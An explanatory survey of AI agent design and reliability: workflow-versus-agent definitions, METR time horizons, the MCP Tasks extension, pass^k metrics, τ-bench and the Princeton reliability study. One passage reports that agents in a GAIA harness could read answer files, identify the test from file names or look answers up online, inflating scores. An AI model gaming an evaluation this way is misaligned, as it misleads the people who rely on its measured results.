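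Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) divides systems by what controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, code directs models and tools along paths that a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model directs the process and its own use of tools. A travel company could handle the rebooking request as a workflow. Its code would always fetch the reservation, use a model only to extract the new date and price limit from the traveller's message, search for flights, compare fares, change the booking if a flight qualified, and send a standard email.

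A workflow might well be the better product for flight changes. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, because agents usually cost more, take longer and can compound their errors. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks. An agent is worth using when nobody can foresee the number or order of the steps, such as when the flight has been cancelled, the traveller has a voucher and the only seats are from another airport. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, makes the same distinction.

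Real systems often combine fixed code with decisions made by a model. An agent's harness can use fixed code to block any change that costs $100 or more, and a workflow can let a model make one decision, such as choosing among three fixed branches. The distinction applies better to individual steps than to entire products.

This has led some researchers to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes systems along four dimensions: autonomy (how far a system operates without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of the tasks it can handle. Neither the flight agent nor the chat model is simply more agentic, because the flight agent is more autonomous and has more effect on the world, while the chat model is more general, since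 it can discuss medicine and tax law.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), rank autonomy by the role left to the user. Their five roles fit the rebooking request roughly as follows:

| User's role | How the rebooking might go |
|---|---|
| Operator | The traveller directs each step and uses the system for help along the way |
| Collaborator | The traveller and the system share the work, and either can take over |
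| Consultant | The system leads but asks about preferences, such as whether 8:10 is too early |
| Approver | The system stops only for matters such as confirming the $74 charge |
| Observer | The system finishes alone, while the traveller can watch and stop it |

Feng and his co-authors argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. This seems right, since developers can make a very capable model wait for approval before every charge or let a poor one run without supervision. But a single level can't fully describe an agent that might search without supervision but need approval to pay. A scale also doesn't remove the need for a cutoff for what counts as an agent. An airline that lets people but not agents use its cheapest booking system still has to decide which callers to refuse.

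Willison's loop, with Anthropic's condition that the model directs it, is probably the most useful definition for telling a stand-alone agent from a model with a plug-in. It classifies the two plain cases correctly and depends on features that an engineer can inspect. The scales are more useful afterwards, for comparing agents.

### How long a run lasts

None of these definitions requires an agent to work for a long time. The flight agent chooses each of its steps and may finish in under a minute, while a program that converts a million old invoices may run all weekend without a model choosing anything.

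A standing agent differs from a single-task agent in that it keeps memory, a schedule or a trigger that can lead to more work without a new request. Duration is a poor way to separate the two. A single-task agent could work on one request for three days and then stop, while a standing agent might spend five seconds a day reading a calendar and do nothing the rest of the time.

The time horizon gives some idea of how much work one request can now contain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In 2025, o3, then a leading model, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

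To find the horizon, METR has people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only four.

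In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours, or two ordinary working days. It also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks, probably because the tasks had become too easy. In its January description of the task set, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few tasks were beyond the latest models. A curve fitted almost entirely to successes cannot accurately show where the success rate would fall to one half.

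*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. METR released a revised test on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of them useful, even though models have improved quickly at coding and other work that a computer can check.

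A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, METR explains. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary from one task to another. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

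The human times are a further source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

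Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

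The largest reservation is that METR's main tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on the company's own research tasks, which are less tidy. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

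Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. The OpenAI figures support him on what agents can do now, since agents failed more than half the time on tasks far shorter than 16 hours. But those figures measure something different from METR's chart, and METR had warned that its tasks were much cleaner than most paid work. METR's horizon is best read as evidence that one well-specified software request can now replace a day or two of skilled work, with a considerable chance of failure. It is not an estimate for tasks like changing a flight, which takes a person ten minutes and involves an airline's website, a card and someone else's rules.

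### A script, a research run and a daily task

Suppose a travel company runs a script every night that uses a model to extract a booking number and a new date from each customer email. The script then changes the bookings. It holds powerful credentials, runs while nobody is watching and can leave hundreds of people on the wrong flight. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, it is still a workflow, because the model never chooses a step. The company would be making a serious mistake if it gave the script less scrutiny than a chat model just because the script is not an agent.

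A small change to the code could change the system's classification. If the script let the model keep searching the customer's old emails until it found the booking number, the model would control that part of the process. The result would be an agent inside a workflow, although the customer would notice no difference.

A research run is a simpler case, despite its length. The traveller might ask for a comparison of compensation rules for delayed flights in six countries. The system spends an hour searching, reading official pages and following references, then returns a report and stops, without changing anything at any airline. It is a stand-alone, single-task agent because the model chooses each search after reading earlier results. It still meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback requirement if the environment is the collection of pages, because the model's choice of page affects which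 references it receives next. A tester has no flight change to check and must judge the report itself, and the traveller may not notice if the report omits an important rule.

Whether a daily task involves a single-task agent or a standing agent depends on what is counted as part of the system. If the traveller asks for an email on any morning when the Friday fare falls below $250, an ordinary scheduler can start a new run at seven each day. Each run searches once, sends an email if the fare is low enough, and stops. Taken alone, each run is the work of a single-task agent. But the scheduler, the saved instruction and the stored login remain active between runs, and together with the agent they form a standing agent.

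Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program would count as independent if it called itself on a certain day of the month. A timer lets a program start without a request each time, but gives it no more choice over its steps. An agent that checks fares daily and emails a traveller when they are low will keep doing so if the traveller cancels the trip but forgets to turn off the check. If the agent stores no record of earlier runs, it will also send a new alert every morning the fare stays low.

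### An agent behind a plug-in

Agents and plug-ins are hardest to tell apart when the plug-in contains an agent. Suppose the airline offers a tool named rebook_trip, which accepts a sentence such as "Friday morning, under $100 extra". The chat model calls the tool once, and another model on the airline's side searches for flights, compares fares, checks for vouchers and changes the reservation. All of these steps appear in the airline's log, but the chat product's log contains only the tool call and the reply.

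An ordinary MCP tool call works poorly for this arrangement. The client is the part of a product's harness that connects to MCP servers. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the client sends a request and by default waits until the server answers. This is fine for a database query, but if the airline's agent takes 20 minutes, a connection somewhere between the two companies may time out.

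The Tasks extension lets the server reply at once with a receipt for work still in progress. For the rebooking, it might look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "task",
   "taskId": "7f31c0de-58a2",
   "status": "working",
   "createdAt": "2026-10-14T15:00:00Z",
   "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-14T15:00:00Z",
   "ttlMs": 3600000,
   "pollIntervalMs": 5000}}
```

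The client checks on the task by sending tasks/get with the identifier, ideally waiting at least five seconds between requests (given here in milliseconds). After an hour, the server may discard the task. The server must store the task before sending the receipt, so if the chat product crashes, it can restart and ask again with the same identifier. When the work ends, the reply to tasks/get contains whatever the original call would have returned.

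The server alone decides whether to answer a call immediately or create a task. The client can only declare, with each request, that it can handle tasks. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification *Tasks* forbids servers from sending task receipts to clients that have not declared this.

If the airline's agent finds only the $120 flight, it can pause. The task's status changes to "input_required", and the next reply to tasks/get includes a question. The client returns the answer with tasks/update. This lets the traveller intervene in a run on another company's computers, if the question reaches them. The protocol's guide to Tasks tells client developers to present such requests "to the user or model", so in some products the chat model might approve the extra $20 itself.

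Two details of the specification could mislead a traveller. A task can be marked "completed" even if the tool reported an error and the flight was not changed. If the client sends tasks/cancel, the server must acknowledge the message but need not stop the task, and the client may stop tracking the task as soon as it sends the request. A product that did so could tell the traveller that the change was cancelled while the airline's agent went on to make it.

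David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, the protocol's lead maintainers, expect more exchanges of this kind. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026), they wrote that "Modern agentic workloads no longer fit the standard request-and-response pattern" because loops can run for longer, servers can send results in pieces, and people need to redirect work while it is under way. They plan to let servers notify clients of events, so that clients do not have to keep checking for them, and to bring Tasks into the main specification once Tasks has matured.

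Soria Parra had agents behind servers in mind. In a talk in Japan that September, reported by ITmedia, he described tasks lasting minutes, weeks or even months, in which a client could give work to an agent on the server side and collect the result at the end. Anthropic made Tasks generally available in Claude on 24 November on three of its subscription plans. According to ITmedia, a server can now run a full agent loop while Claude continues with other work. ZoomInfo, which sells business data, was already using the feature for research that had previously taken several prompts.

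These statements come from the protocol's developers and early adopters, and they do not show how many plug-ins have agents behind them. Outsiders would have difficulty counting them. A task receipt contains an identifier, a status, timing information and perhaps a short message, but it has no field showing whether a language model, a fixed program or an employee is doing the work. A server can also run an agent behind an ordinary call if the agent is fast enough.

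Franklin and Graesser's idea of subagents is a sensible way to describe the arrangement. They discussed Sumpy, a program that maintained a file system, with smaller parts for exploring, compressing and backing up files. Because each part sensed and acted on its own, they regarded Sumpy as both one agent and a system of several. Likewise, the chat model and the airline's agent carry out the rebooking request together. If the chat model makes only one call, the airline's system is the only part with a loop, but the traveller has still delegated the task to an agent, perhaps without realising it.

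### Evaluation, access and explanation

What a tester has to evaluate depends on who chooses the next step. For the chat model with a flight-status plug-in, it may be enough to check that the model makes the right call and reports the reply accurately, because the traveller then decides what to do. If the model chooses its next action after each result, the tester needs complete runs with the actual harness and tools. Testing the model alone doesn't cover the $100 check in the harness, the wording of the tool descriptions or the limit on the number of steps.

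When another agent runs behind a plug-in, the chat product's developer also has to test the two together. For example, an airline could replace the model behind its rebook_trip plug-in without changing the plug-in's name or description. The developer's tests of the chat model alone would still pass, but travellers could start getting different flights.

Identifying who holds the credentials shows whom to grant access. In the original design, the flight agent's harness needs access to both the booking and the mailbox. With rebook_trip, the airline's agent needs authority to change one reservation and charge a limited amount, while the mail login can stay with the chat product. A model's place in the conversation is a poor guide to the access it needs, because the model the traveller talks to may need very little, while one the traveller never encounters may need permission to charge a card.

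When a person can intervene affects both what access an agent should have and how it should be tested. If the airline's agent can charge a card without asking anyone, the limit on charges has to be built into its permission. If it must ask first, testers should check that the question reaches the traveller and that a refusal stops the charge.

The records that remain afterwards determine who can explain what happened. Suppose the traveller ends up on the 10:30 flight at an extra cost of $131. The airline's records can confirm the change but may not show why it happened. If the chat product's log shows that the call included "under $100 extra", the traveller should ask the airline why its agent exceeded the limit. If the call left out the limit, the airline's agent may have followed its instructions exactly, and the company that runs the chat product has to explain the change.

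## How consistently agents complete the same task

To find out how often the flight agent would make the mistake of booking the 10:30 at $131 extra, a tester has to reset the reservation to Thursday and send the identical request many times. Even a simple question can produce different answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a chatbot that New York City launched for businesses in 2024. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers.

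### Counting successes over repeated runs

Testers summarise repeated runs with pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for that task

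pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. An airline can't let an agent change a booking ten times and keep the best change. It has more use for pass^k, which for k = 8 is the chance that eight customers with the same request all get what they asked for. The two names are easy to mix up. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, quote a well-known pass^8 score as "pass@8".

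Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave an estimator for it. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose four of five runs of the flight request succeed, and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.40. A common shortcut raises the success rate to the power k, giving 0.8³, or about 0.51. This is too high because the shortcut can count the same successful run two or three times. If each run can be chosen only once, the chances of picking a success are 4/5, then 3/4, then 2/3, and their product is 0.40. This estimate is right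 on average because k independent runs all succeed with probability p^k, where p is the agent's true success rate on the task.

Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs of each task. With exactly k runs, each task scores either 1 or 0, so three runs per task can give a reasonable estimate of pass^3 for a large set of tasks but only a very rough one for any single task.

### Two agents with the same average

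An average success rate does not determine consistency. Both agents below complete 90% of their runs:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.90 | Over 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A customer with a random request is equally likely to get a bad result from either agent. The second agent is easier for a company to manage, though, because the company can find the tasks that always fail and give them to its staff, whereas with the first agent any task might fail on any day.

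An average score alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. Raising the average to the power k gives the right answer only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If some tasks are easier than others, the true pass^k is higher.

### Small errors over many steps

Agents are usually less consistent on longer runs. If each step is correct 99% of the time and a single error ruins the run, the flight agent's four tool calls all succeed about 96% of the time. A run of 50 steps succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

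This product assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If it repaired half its errors, the effective error rate would be 0.5% per step, and about 78% of 50-step runs would succeed.

The product is also accurate only if errors are independent across steps, and in practice they often cluster. In an extreme case, an outage at the airline might make every step fail in one run out of 100, while the other 99 runs contain no errors. The agent would still be 99% accurate per step, but 99% of its runs would succeed.

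An error rate that rises during a run has the opposite effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. A fall like this may come partly from the scoring, as it did in the chains of calls that Noorain and colleagues tested.

### τ-bench and its simulated customers

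Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a customer-service software company, to test agents on requests much like the flight change. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, originally played by GPT-4. The customer has private instructions, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic-economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

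When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. In one retail task, the agent must return a water bottle, leave everything else unchanged and tell the customer the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The wording can otherwise vary.

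This makes scoring quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can score 1 and still break the policy. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm would leave the database in the right state.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, meaning the chance that it succeeds in all eight runs of the same task, was about 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks very consistently and others poorly.

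Those scores are now mostly out of date. Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely exceed 80% pass^1 on airline, retail and telecom tasks. In March it released τ-Knowledge, a harder test that requires agents to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of these tasks on the first try, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. Even when agents were given the right documents, the best score was only about 40%, so finding the documents was not the only difficulty.

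*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests newer models on data-analysis tasks with several stages. On the "C-stop" group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it never succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. On the "B-divert" group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best score was 0.111. Failures on that group recurred across attempts, so rerunning a task would not have helped much.

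τ-bench itself has had serious faults. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test notes that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that followed the policy perfectly could therefore fail some of them every time. Sierra has since added many corrections proposed by outside users. The university also removed one agent's airline results in December 2025, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

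The simulated customer is another source of error because it is also a language model whose replies vary. If its instructions don't name a payment method, it may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and only one will match the expected database. Yao and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguities by running each retail task more than 40 times and checking the ones with low success rates. But pass^k on τ-bench still depends on both the agent and the customer, so an inconsistent customer can make the agent look worse than it is.

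### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, wanted a fuller measure of reliability than a success rate. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and settled on four dimensions: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they meant limited harm when something goes wrong. They divided these into 12 metrics, each scored so that higher is better:

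| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | How far repeated runs agree on success or failure |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often runs use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between action sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
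| Robustness | Faults, changed tool formats, reworded requests (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
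| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken constraint |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. The total excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but disastrous violation.

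The evaluation covered 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 4.5 Opus, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5.2 separately. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench supplied the 26 airline tasks that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. It was also tested with five rewordings of each request, altered tool formats and injected service failures, and it rated its confidence after each run. A language model judged violations of rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

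Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months covered, while overall reliability improved modestly on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt. They chose similar types of action each time, but often in a different order. Most handled technical faults well, yet some did much worse when the request was reworded. Larger models tended to be better calibrated but were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to approach a task. Newer models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

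Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* later added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than the models before them. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The update also corrected the formula for outcome consistency after four outside readers pointed out an error. The original divided the variance of the runs by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. For four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.20 and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.16, so the formula gave −0.25, which the software rounded up to zero. Any task with a single disagreement scored zero. The corrected formula is

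consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

which gives 0.36 for four successes out of five, 0.04 for three and 1 for five. It also gives 1 for five failures.

In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan originally reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. That range is actually the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. It is still useful, but it isn't comparable with the corrected scores.

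The harness is another reason for caution. The researchers used one harness for each set of tasks, so the scores apply to a model in that harness. When they audited the GAIA harness, they found that agents could read the correct answers in a file, identify the test from file names or look up the answers online, which could have inflated accuracy. Agents had also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, so those consistent failures were unrelated to the model. The researchers fixed these problems, documented the changes and reported that the general trend still held.

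Sampling settings may also have affected the trend. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but they could not do this for reasoning models, which ran on their default settings. Newer models are more often reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from this difference.

A more basic problem is that growth in accuracy is hard to compare with growth in reliability. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but an agent that starts at 0.69 has little room to improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, above ten of the other 14, largely because it failed so consistently. Accuracy and overall reliability are also not independent, since the six most reliable agents are the six most accurate. The data do show that some agents solve a task once and then fail it, and that this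 persists in newer models, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends much more on how one builds the scale.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They acknowledged that their choice of metrics was partly subjective, but said they had fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. They also recommended that companies look at the individual metrics that matter to them and build their own tests. An airline, for instance, might care much less about varying computing costs than about wrong bookings.

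They also considered whether high enough accuracy would make reliability unimportant. They say unsupervised work with high stakes would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last, although extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. Their expectation seems reasonable given experience in other kinds of engineering, but their data cover too short a period to test it.

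### Do runs fail by drifting off course?

Lee (2026) proposes a reason why an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails at the same task on the next in *Capable but Unreliable*. He analysed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve applications such as Gmail, Google Calendar and online shops, and take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average.

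Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0% and had mixed results in 22.5%. Pooled over all the models, pass^3 (success in all three runs) is therefore 12.5% and pass@3 (success in at least one) is 35.0%.

Lee argues that successful runs of a task tend to use the same tools, and that runs fail when random variation leads the agent to deviate from them. He defined a task's "canonical" tools as those that appeared in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models in the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of canonical tools it used divided by the total number of distinct tools that were canonical, used in the run, or both. If the canonical tools for the flight request were the four used earlier, a run that skipped send_email and added a web search would have used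 three canonical tools out of five tools in total, for an adherence of 0.6.

For pairs of model and task with mixed results, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.077. Each comparison uses the same model and task, so neither model ability nor task difficulty can explain the difference. The difference also remained after several checks, such as adjusting for run length. This is good evidence that failed runs use somewhat less typical tools.

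The evidence that unusual tool use causes the failures is much weaker. Successful runs adhered more closely than failed ones in only 59.8% of the mixed pairs. The two showed no clear difference through the first half of a run, and most of the gap appeared after the three-quarter mark. Lee takes this as a sign of gradual drift, but an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools as a workaround or stop before the usual last step. For example, a flight agent that gives up before sending the email has missed a canonical tool because the run failed.

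He also found that one unusual call raised the probability of another by 22.7 percentage points. This could be drift or an agent repeating a call that didn't work. Agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, in both successful and failed runs. Runs that left the path earlier were also no more likely to fail, which is hard to reconcile with damage that accumulates over time.

The measure also doesn't account for arguments or order. A run that booked offer F95 instead of F81 would have perfect adherence even though it put the traveller on the wrong flight.

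Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. He did not restart any runs, and the estimate assumes that the new runs would adhere as closely as successful ones and that adherence would have the predicted effect. He acknowledges that some hidden factor could affect both adherence and success, and suggests an experiment in which some runs continue unchanged while others return to the usual tools. Until someone runs that experiment, drift is only a plausible explanation for some failures. Even if the experiment supported it, drift would explain a minority of failures, since about 85% of the failed runs came from pairs in which all three attempts failed.

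### Consistent steps and longer tasks

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked at the tool calls themselves. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times per task. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

The models were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments they passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. Argument consistency averaged 0.52 on vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on clearly specified ones. Differences between models in argument consistency were not statistically significant. If an agent is inconsistent, writing a clearer request may help more than switching models.

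Differences in the tasks probably explain most of the apparent conflict with the Princeton finding that agents vary in the order of their actions. Yagubyan's tasks usually took two or three calls, which leaves little room for a different order, while GAIA's questions are more open-ended. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, whereas Lee found no clear gap until late. This is partly because two steps make up most of a three-call run. In addition, Yagubyan recorded any difference between runs, while Lee looked for differences between successful and failed runs.

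Combinations of model and task with more consistent tool sequences gave correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for less consistent ones. Variation in arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is too reassuring for tasks like the flight change, where the argument could change from F81 to F95. Much of the variation in his tests was in date formats, search terms or the wording of a message. Vague tasks may also have lowered both consistency and correctness, in which case a consistent sequence could reflect an easy task more than a dependable agent.

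Khanal and colleagues studied what happens as tasks get longer. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each with two kinds of harness, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, the same yardstick that METR uses for its time horizon. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on those of two hours or more. Partial-credit scores, which reward completed parts of a task, show that the decline depended heavily on the type of work:

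| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Processing documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, so the time a person takes doesn't reliably show how many chances an agent has to make a mistake. Giving the agents a notepad for storing observations helped none of the ten models on long tasks and made some of them worse.

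Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than multiplying probabilities would predict, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Qwen3 30B, their example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model achieved 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, succeeded on 62.6% of long tasks, compared with a prediction of about 30%. The results show that success clearly declines with task length, but they don't support a general rule that it declines faster than this calculation predicts.

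The "variance amplification factor" used by Khanal and colleagues compares how much success rates vary between long tasks with how much they vary between short ones, so it does not measure whether repeated runs agree. The strongest models had the highest values, around 2.5, which they interpret as a sign of capability. Most of this result follows from the models' average success rates. A model that succeeds on nearly every short task has almost no variation there, and any drop on longer tasks creates some, which raises the factor. For choosing an agent, pass^k at each task length would be more informative.

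### Whether an agent's uncertainty predicts its errors

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if its confidence fell before a mistake, because the harness could then stop and ask the traveller. The agent's confidence would have to generally be lower for incorrect calls than for correct ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Calibration means that calls made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the harness can't use that confidence to decide which calls to stop.

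The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct call has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the updated tracker, the Princeton group's agents had AUROC scores from 0.54 to 0.75 when they rated their own confidence after a run.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested whether confidence could flag a wrong call before the harness runs it. They used single-turn questions from the Berkeley leaderboard and eight open models with between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters. The best of the standard methods was also one of the simplest. It adds up the model's uncertainty about each token in the call:

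U = −Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. If a call had three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, U would be about 0.53, almost all of it from the last token. In a real call, that might be the token that decides between F81 and F95.

This method had an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined set of answerable questions. Methods that sampled ten versions of each call and measured their disagreement scored 0.68 to 0.72, seemingly because models assign high probability to most tokens in a call. The average is 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to ordinary factual questions. In one example, a model added an unwanted year to a search for a sculpture, and comparing the sampled calls could not reveal the mistake because they all meant the same thing. Agreement between repeated calls is therefore weak evidence that a call is right.

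Counting only the tokens that affect a call's meaning, and ignoring required punctuation, raised the AUROC to 0.78. Ye and colleagues caution that this gain was not statistically significant, though the change improved calibration.

They also measured how accuracy would change if a harness refused to run the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty. On the hardest questions, which required choosing among several functions and making several calls, accuracy on the remaining calls rose from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 requests, about 21 would go wrong without this filter. The harness would block 30, about 11 of them wrong and 19 right, and about 10 wrong calls would still run.

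Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Few travellers would want to answer 19 needless questions to prevent 11 mistaken searches, because the agent can search again. Many would accept needless questions before a change_booking call, where a mistake can cost $131 and lose them a seat on the right flight. A developer could therefore set a strict limit on uncertainty for tools that change something and a loose one, or none, for tools that only read. But the results come from small models making single calls, so the developer would have to measure the right limits again for a larger model in a complete run.

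## Changes to external services: lost replies, repeated actions and undoing

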